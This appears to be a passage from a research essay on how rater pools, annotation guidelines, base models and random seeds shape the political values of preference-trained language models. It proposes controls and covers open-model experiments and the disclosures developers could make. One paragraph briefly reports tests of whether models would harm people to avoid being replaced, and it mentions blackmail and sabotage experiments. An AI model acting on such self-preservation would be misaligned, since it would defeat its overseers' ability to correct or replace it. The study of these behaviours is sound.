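With one model per cell, researchers can't tell an effect from random variation between training runs. Suppose scores for models in the same cell have a standard deviation of 2 points, and researchers train four models per cell, or 32 in all. The estimated pool effect under detailed guidelines then has a standard error of 1 point. The 12-point effect under bare guidelines would be clear, but the 2-point effect would be barely detectable. Halving the standard error would take 16 models per cell, or 128 in all.

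Random seeds can affect a model's values more than its knowledge. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) trained each model with three seeds and tested for 32 cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with "90% survival" to one with "10% mortality". Bias scores varied somewhat more across seeds than scores on a general knowledge test. Some biases were close to zero with one seed and much stronger with another.

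Extra seeds measure only the noise in training. If the liberal pool happens to include three unusually strict people, their ratings will affect every model trained on that pool, however many seeds the researchers use.

### Controls

Training models on two random halves of one rater pool would show how much the models differ by chance. Ali and colleagues' experiment lacked this control. The halves should be the same size as the liberal and conservative groups, since small groups differ more by chance.

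The harmfulness ratings above suggest how large the background difference could be. Two random pools of 40 raters, about the size of InstructGPT's, would typically differ by more than 0.1 on that study's scale, even if every rater judged many texts. Women's ratings were only 0.06 higher than men's. Each group would need more than 900 raters for a gap of that size to be twice its standard error. Preference data may need fewer raters, because a rater's general strictness cancels out when they compare texts.

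Researchers have used this kind of control when predicting ratings. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* compared models given each rater's demographic group with models given randomly shuffled groups, and the real groups did not improve predictions. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) reports that demographics contribute substantially when several attributes are combined instead of used one at a time. But a rare combination of traits can identify an individual, so a fair test also needs a model given only rater IDs. Orlikowski and colleagues point out that several earlier studies reporting gains from demographics left out that comparison.

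To separate the effect of hiring from that of the guidelines, researchers could test all candidates for agreement with the developer, hire them whatever their score, and randomly assign them detailed or bare guidelines. If those who would have passed the test agree with the developer even under bare guidelines, selection explains much of the agreement. If those who would have failed come to agree when given detailed guidelines, the guidelines explain much of it.

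In one arm of the experiment, a single fixed AI model judges every pair of replies under both sets of guidelines, which isolates the effect of the wording. AI raters do respond to such instructions. In *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026), models labelled substantially better on every dataset when given the guidelines written for human annotators than when given a minimal instruction. But an AI rater has its own leanings, and this arm can't show how human raters would apply the same guidelines.

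A related arm would train the model on randomly chosen labels. These labels contain no preferences, so if the model still moves left, the movement comes from the replies or the training procedure. Uninformative signals can also change a model's results in other kinds of training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) cites work in which meaningless rewards were as effective as correct ones because the model's earlier training data had contained the test.

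Testing checkpoints saved during training shows when a leaning appears. If two models give the same answers before preference optimization but different answers afterward, the likely cause is the difference in the ratings used to train them. If the leaning was there beforehand, the raters who compared replies did not introduce it, though they may have strengthened it. Researchers should save checkpoints more often early in training, since stances often change fastest then.

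**Preference pairs that differ in values.** An experiment that uses only ordinary pairs might find no effect of the rater pool just because the two replies in a pair rarely take different positions. Pairs with opposing positions rule out that explanation, but they exaggerate how much raters matter in a normal pipeline. The best design includes both kinds and treats the kind of pair as another factor.

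### Studies that vary more than one factor

The experiment closest to the full design studied polite speech. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, crossed two starting models (Qwen and Llama), two preference datasets (UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF) and two training methods (DPO and PPO). They asked the models what a speaker would say about, for example, a bad cake, and used the word choices to estimate the relative weight given to honesty and kindness. The starting model seemed to affect this weighting more than the dataset or the training method did, and most of the change came in the first quarter of preference training.

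In their results, the effect of the starting model also appears to depend on the training method. One measure is the balance a speaker wants to appear to strike, from 0 for pure kindness to 1 for pure information. All four combinations of model and dataset ended near 0.7 with PPO, but with DPO the Qwen models ended close to 1 and the Llama models lower. A team that used only PPO would have found almost no effect of the starting model on this measure.

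Murthy and colleagues trained only one model per combination, and their error bars show variation across wordings of the task, not across repeated training runs. They started from instruction-tuned models, so the differences between those models include the effects of whatever Alibaba and Meta did after pretraining. The datasets differ in their prompts and replies as well as in their judges, since people rated HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback is synthetic. For PPO, they used one reward model trained on parts of both datasets, which may have hidden differences between the datasets.

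Itzhak and colleagues repeated their runs but crossed only two factors, base model and instruction data. They trained OLMo-7B and T5-11B on each of two instruction datasets with three seeds, making 12 models. Models that shared a base resembled one another more than models that shared instruction data. Both groupings were weak, though. On a standard measure of how cleanly models fall into groups, where 1 is perfect separation, grouping by base scored 0.104 and grouping by instruction data scored 0.028. The researchers found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had trained.

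This seems to contradict Bhatia and colleagues, who found that demonstrations quickly overrode what the base model had learned about taking sides. Part of the disagreement may come from how much the datasets and base models differed within each study. Bhatia and colleagues' two datasets differed sharply, while their base models may have started with similar political leanings. OLMo and T5 differ in design and size as well as training text, and Itzhak and colleagues updated the models with a method that approximates full training using less computation. Susceptibility to framing may also be harder to change through training than a habit of declining to take sides.

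Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested written rules more cleanly in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They trained two copies of a Llama base model, each on synthetic documents about a different specification of how the model should behave. Both specifications gave the same preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie, but one explained them by a commitment to affordable things and the other by a preference for American culture. They then trained both models on identical conversations about cheese.

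The first model preferred cheaper art, transport and fashion, and the second endorsed more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Each result is an average over four seeds. Since only the specification differed, this is good evidence that a developer's text can change a model's political opinions, which the experiments on blackmail and sabotage could not show. Models trained on the documents but not the cheese conversations showed the intended values less strongly, so the rules and the demonstrations worked together. But this is a toy example and no rater had to interpret either specification, so it does not show how much a rulebook influences a model when it reaches the model only through people's choices.

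Li and colleagues also compared three specifications with the same five core rules. One had only the rules, another also explained the reasons for them, and a third added detailed sub-rules until it was as long as the second. In tests of whether a model would harm people to avoid being replaced, both longer versions worked better than the rules alone. The explanations did more than the sub-rules to stop models from twisting a rule to justify a harmful act. A factorial experiment could therefore make guidelines "detailed" in several ways, and researchers who want to know which kind of detail matters should compare versions of the same length.

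Changing one factor at a time takes fewer runs than testing every combination, but it misses interactions. *AIR* (2025) takes this approach to preference data, testing the method of judging, the prompts and the pairs of replies in separate experiments. In the invented example, this approach might start from base A with detailed guidelines and conservative raters, at 50 percent. Changing only the rater pool adds 2 points, changing only the guidelines subtracts 2 and changing only the base adds 6. Adding these effects together predicts 56 percent when all three factors change, but the table gives 66.

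The next table lists the main studies by design.

| Study | Varied | Held fixed | Could not tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Santurkar and colleagues | Model, before or after tuning | Survey questions | Whether raters, guidelines or demonstrations caused the shift |
| Röttger and colleagues, on hate speech | Guidelines | Posts | Whether trained chatbots would differ |
| Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues | Guidelines; raters' politics and gender | Sentences | Which wording widened the gap |
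| Ali and colleagues | Rater group, scale, handling of disagreement, algorithm | Definitions | Whether detailed rules would close the gap |
| Huang and colleagues | Constitution | Pretraining data, human ratings, prompts, seed | How much seeds alone change the results |
| Li and colleagues | Specification | Base model, fine-tuning data | How raters would apply it |
| Christian and colleagues | Base model; source and amount of preference data | Training settings | Whether word preferences become political positions |
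| Itzhak and colleagues | Base model, instruction data, seed | Bias tests | Whether political values behave like cognitive biases |
| Murthy and colleagues | Starting model, preference data, algorithm | Test scenarios | How much repeated runs differ |
| Bhatia and colleagues | Base model, demonstrations, preference data, algorithm | Test questions | What the pretraining text contributed |
| Liu and colleagues | Starting lean, later data, training method | Base model | Whether free conversation changes in the same way |
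| Ceron and colleagues | Model and training stage | Policy statements | Whether the data caused the stances |
| Bladon and Bent | Base or chat version | Scenarios | Which part of later training caused the shift |
| Anthropic, on value trade-offs | Developer and model version | Scenarios | Whether specifications or data caused the differences |

Only Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues crossed guidelines with raters' politics, and they studied ratings, not chatbots trained on them. None of these studies measured how much the pool effect drops when detailed rules replace bare ones, which matters most in the invented example.

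### What outsiders can do with fully open models

Researchers outside the large companies can run much of this design on fully open models. The Allen Institute for AI, for example, released OLMo 3 with its training data, code, and intermediate checkpoints. An outside researcher can start from the base model, replace the preference data with ratings from two pools of raters, and keep the rest of the training process the same.

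Preference data is also among the cheaper things to replace. Ettinger and colleagues write that training the largest OLMo 3 model took about 56 days on 1,024 processors, which would cost $2.75 million at market rates. Pretraining took about 47 of those days. Later training took the other nine, including repeated runs to find good settings. The family's smaller model needs less computing power.

Varying the pretraining text is much harder, and Itzhak and colleagues call it "costly and unrealistic". A small version may be possible, because the institute also released a sample of 150 billion tokens from the nearly 6 trillion in the full run. Researchers could make two copies of the sample, remove some left-leaning documents from one and some right-leaning documents from the other, and pretrain a small model of the same design on each, so that the models differ only in their political text. But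 small models may be too erratic for this test. Pythia, which is larger than many models a university could afford to pretrain, often gave invalid answers to political questions.

Comparing existing open models is easier, but their training text differs less than it seems to. Ceron and colleagues found that OLMo 3 shares seven training datasets with Marin, another fully open model, and two large ones with Apertus.

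Open data also shows that a "base model" may already have been trained on text that resembles demonstrations. The last part of OLMo 3's pretraining included instructions and worked reasoning to prepare the model for later training, so a leaning in the finished base model could come partly from that material. Testing the copy saved just before it was added would help separate its influence from that of the earlier pretraining text. Few other developers publish such a copy.

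If the training data is open, researchers can also search it for examples that resemble an answer. Bhatia and colleagues did something similar when they searched by meaning for training examples on their test topics. A match shows only that the model was trained on similar text. To show that the examples caused the answer, researchers have to remove or rewrite them, retrain the model and see whether the answer changes. The obvious examples may not be the cause, as Google DeepMind's researchers found with Gemini's date confusion.

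### Before and after a change in guidelines

For closed models, outsiders have to rely on changes that developers make themselves. When OpenAI revises its Model Spec, researchers can compare its models' answers before and after. A simple comparison of averages would mislead them if the answers were already changing. An interrupted time series allows for that:

$$Y_t = a + b\,t + c\,D_t + d\,D_t\,(t - t_0) + \varepsilon_t$$

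$Y_t$ is the score at time $t$, and $D_t$ is 0 before the revision at time $t_0$ and 1 afterwards. The trend before the revision is $b$, the jump at the revision is $c$, and the change in the trend is $d$.

Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, used this method on a related question. In 2022, major language technology conferences began using a checklist to ask authors to describe their data and annotation. The researchers measured how fully papers from 2018 to 2025 reported on their annotators, and found no evidence that the checklist had a substantial immediate effect. Reporting was better after 2022 than before, but that doesn't show that the checklist worked, because reporting had been improving since 2018. It rose only slightly in 2022 and then improved more slowly than before.

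Kunilovskaya and colleagues also considered explanations that apply equally to chatbots. Another conference had introduced a similar checklist in 2021, so authors may have changed their habits early. Similarly, OpenAI usually writes its Spec before its models behave as described, so a model's answers may change well before or after the publication date. The mix of papers had also changed, with many more studies using people to evaluate models. The researchers therefore analysed the two main types of study separately and found that reporting levelled off in both.

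A test on chatbots would need to ask a fixed set of questions at least weekly, starting well before the revision being studied. Some questions should cover topics that the revision doesn't address. For example, suppose that ChatGPT corrected false premises about immigration 60 percent of the time before OpenAI's August 2026 revision on false premises and 75 percent afterwards, while its scores on unrelated political questions rose by 10 points (these figures are invented). Only about 5 of the 15 points could then be credited to the revision. Asking another company's chatbot the same questions would help rule out changes that affected the whole industry.

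Researchers should also send the questions through both the company's app and its API. If the answers change only in the app, a new system prompt is the likely cause. The hardest problem is that developers often release a new model along with new guidelines. Outsiders can then attribute the change to the release as a whole but not to the guidelines, unless the company keeps the old model available and says which version of the guidelines it used to train each model.

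### What developers would have to publish

The companies already have much of the necessary information. Most useful would be every version of the guidelines, with dates, worked examples and staff answers to raters' questions. The examples are essential because xAI's principles sounded neutral until its examples showed how tutors should apply them.

Outsiders also need the rating records, which should include both replies, the choice, the date, the version of the guidelines and an anonymous number for the rater for each judgment. Researchers could then run a strong test without any retraining by checking whether the same person chose differently after the guidelines changed. If OpenAI had published such records for InstructGPT, outsiders could have seen how far each rater followed the company's switch from putting helpfulness first to putting truthfulness and harmlessness first. Rater numbers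 would also let researchers split the raters into random halves.

Developers would also have to describe their screening, including the test questions, the pass mark and the number of people who failed. In *CrowdWorkSheets*, Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues (2022) propose questions for documenting annotated datasets, including one about which perspectives the developer screened out and how. In their hypothetical example, a team rejects anyone who does not label certain tweets as toxic. That may be sensible, but anyone studying the data needs to know about it, because the screening would partly explain why the raters agree on toxicity.

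If a model did the judging or wrote the demonstrations, the developer should name the model and version and publish the prompts. Kunilovskaya and colleagues recommend similar standards for machine annotation.

Academic researchers often leave out this information too, even though they have fewer commercial secrets to protect. Kunilovskaya and colleagues examined 2,667 annotation tasks. For 90.4 percent of the tasks, papers reported how they recruited annotators, but they released the guidelines for only 34.1 percent and described annotators' training for 18.7 percent. For the 72 tasks that the team checked by hand, no paper reported the annotators' political orientation, the trait that matters most for this dispute.

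Privacy is a legitimate reason for caution, since a few demographic details can identify someone in a pool of 40 people. Díaz and colleagues warn about this risk and ask developers for aggregated statistics instead. But researchers could not use totals for the whole pool to test whether liberals and conservatives judged the same replies differently. A company could run that analysis itself and publish the results for each group, or give vetted researchers access to the individual records under a confidentiality agreement.
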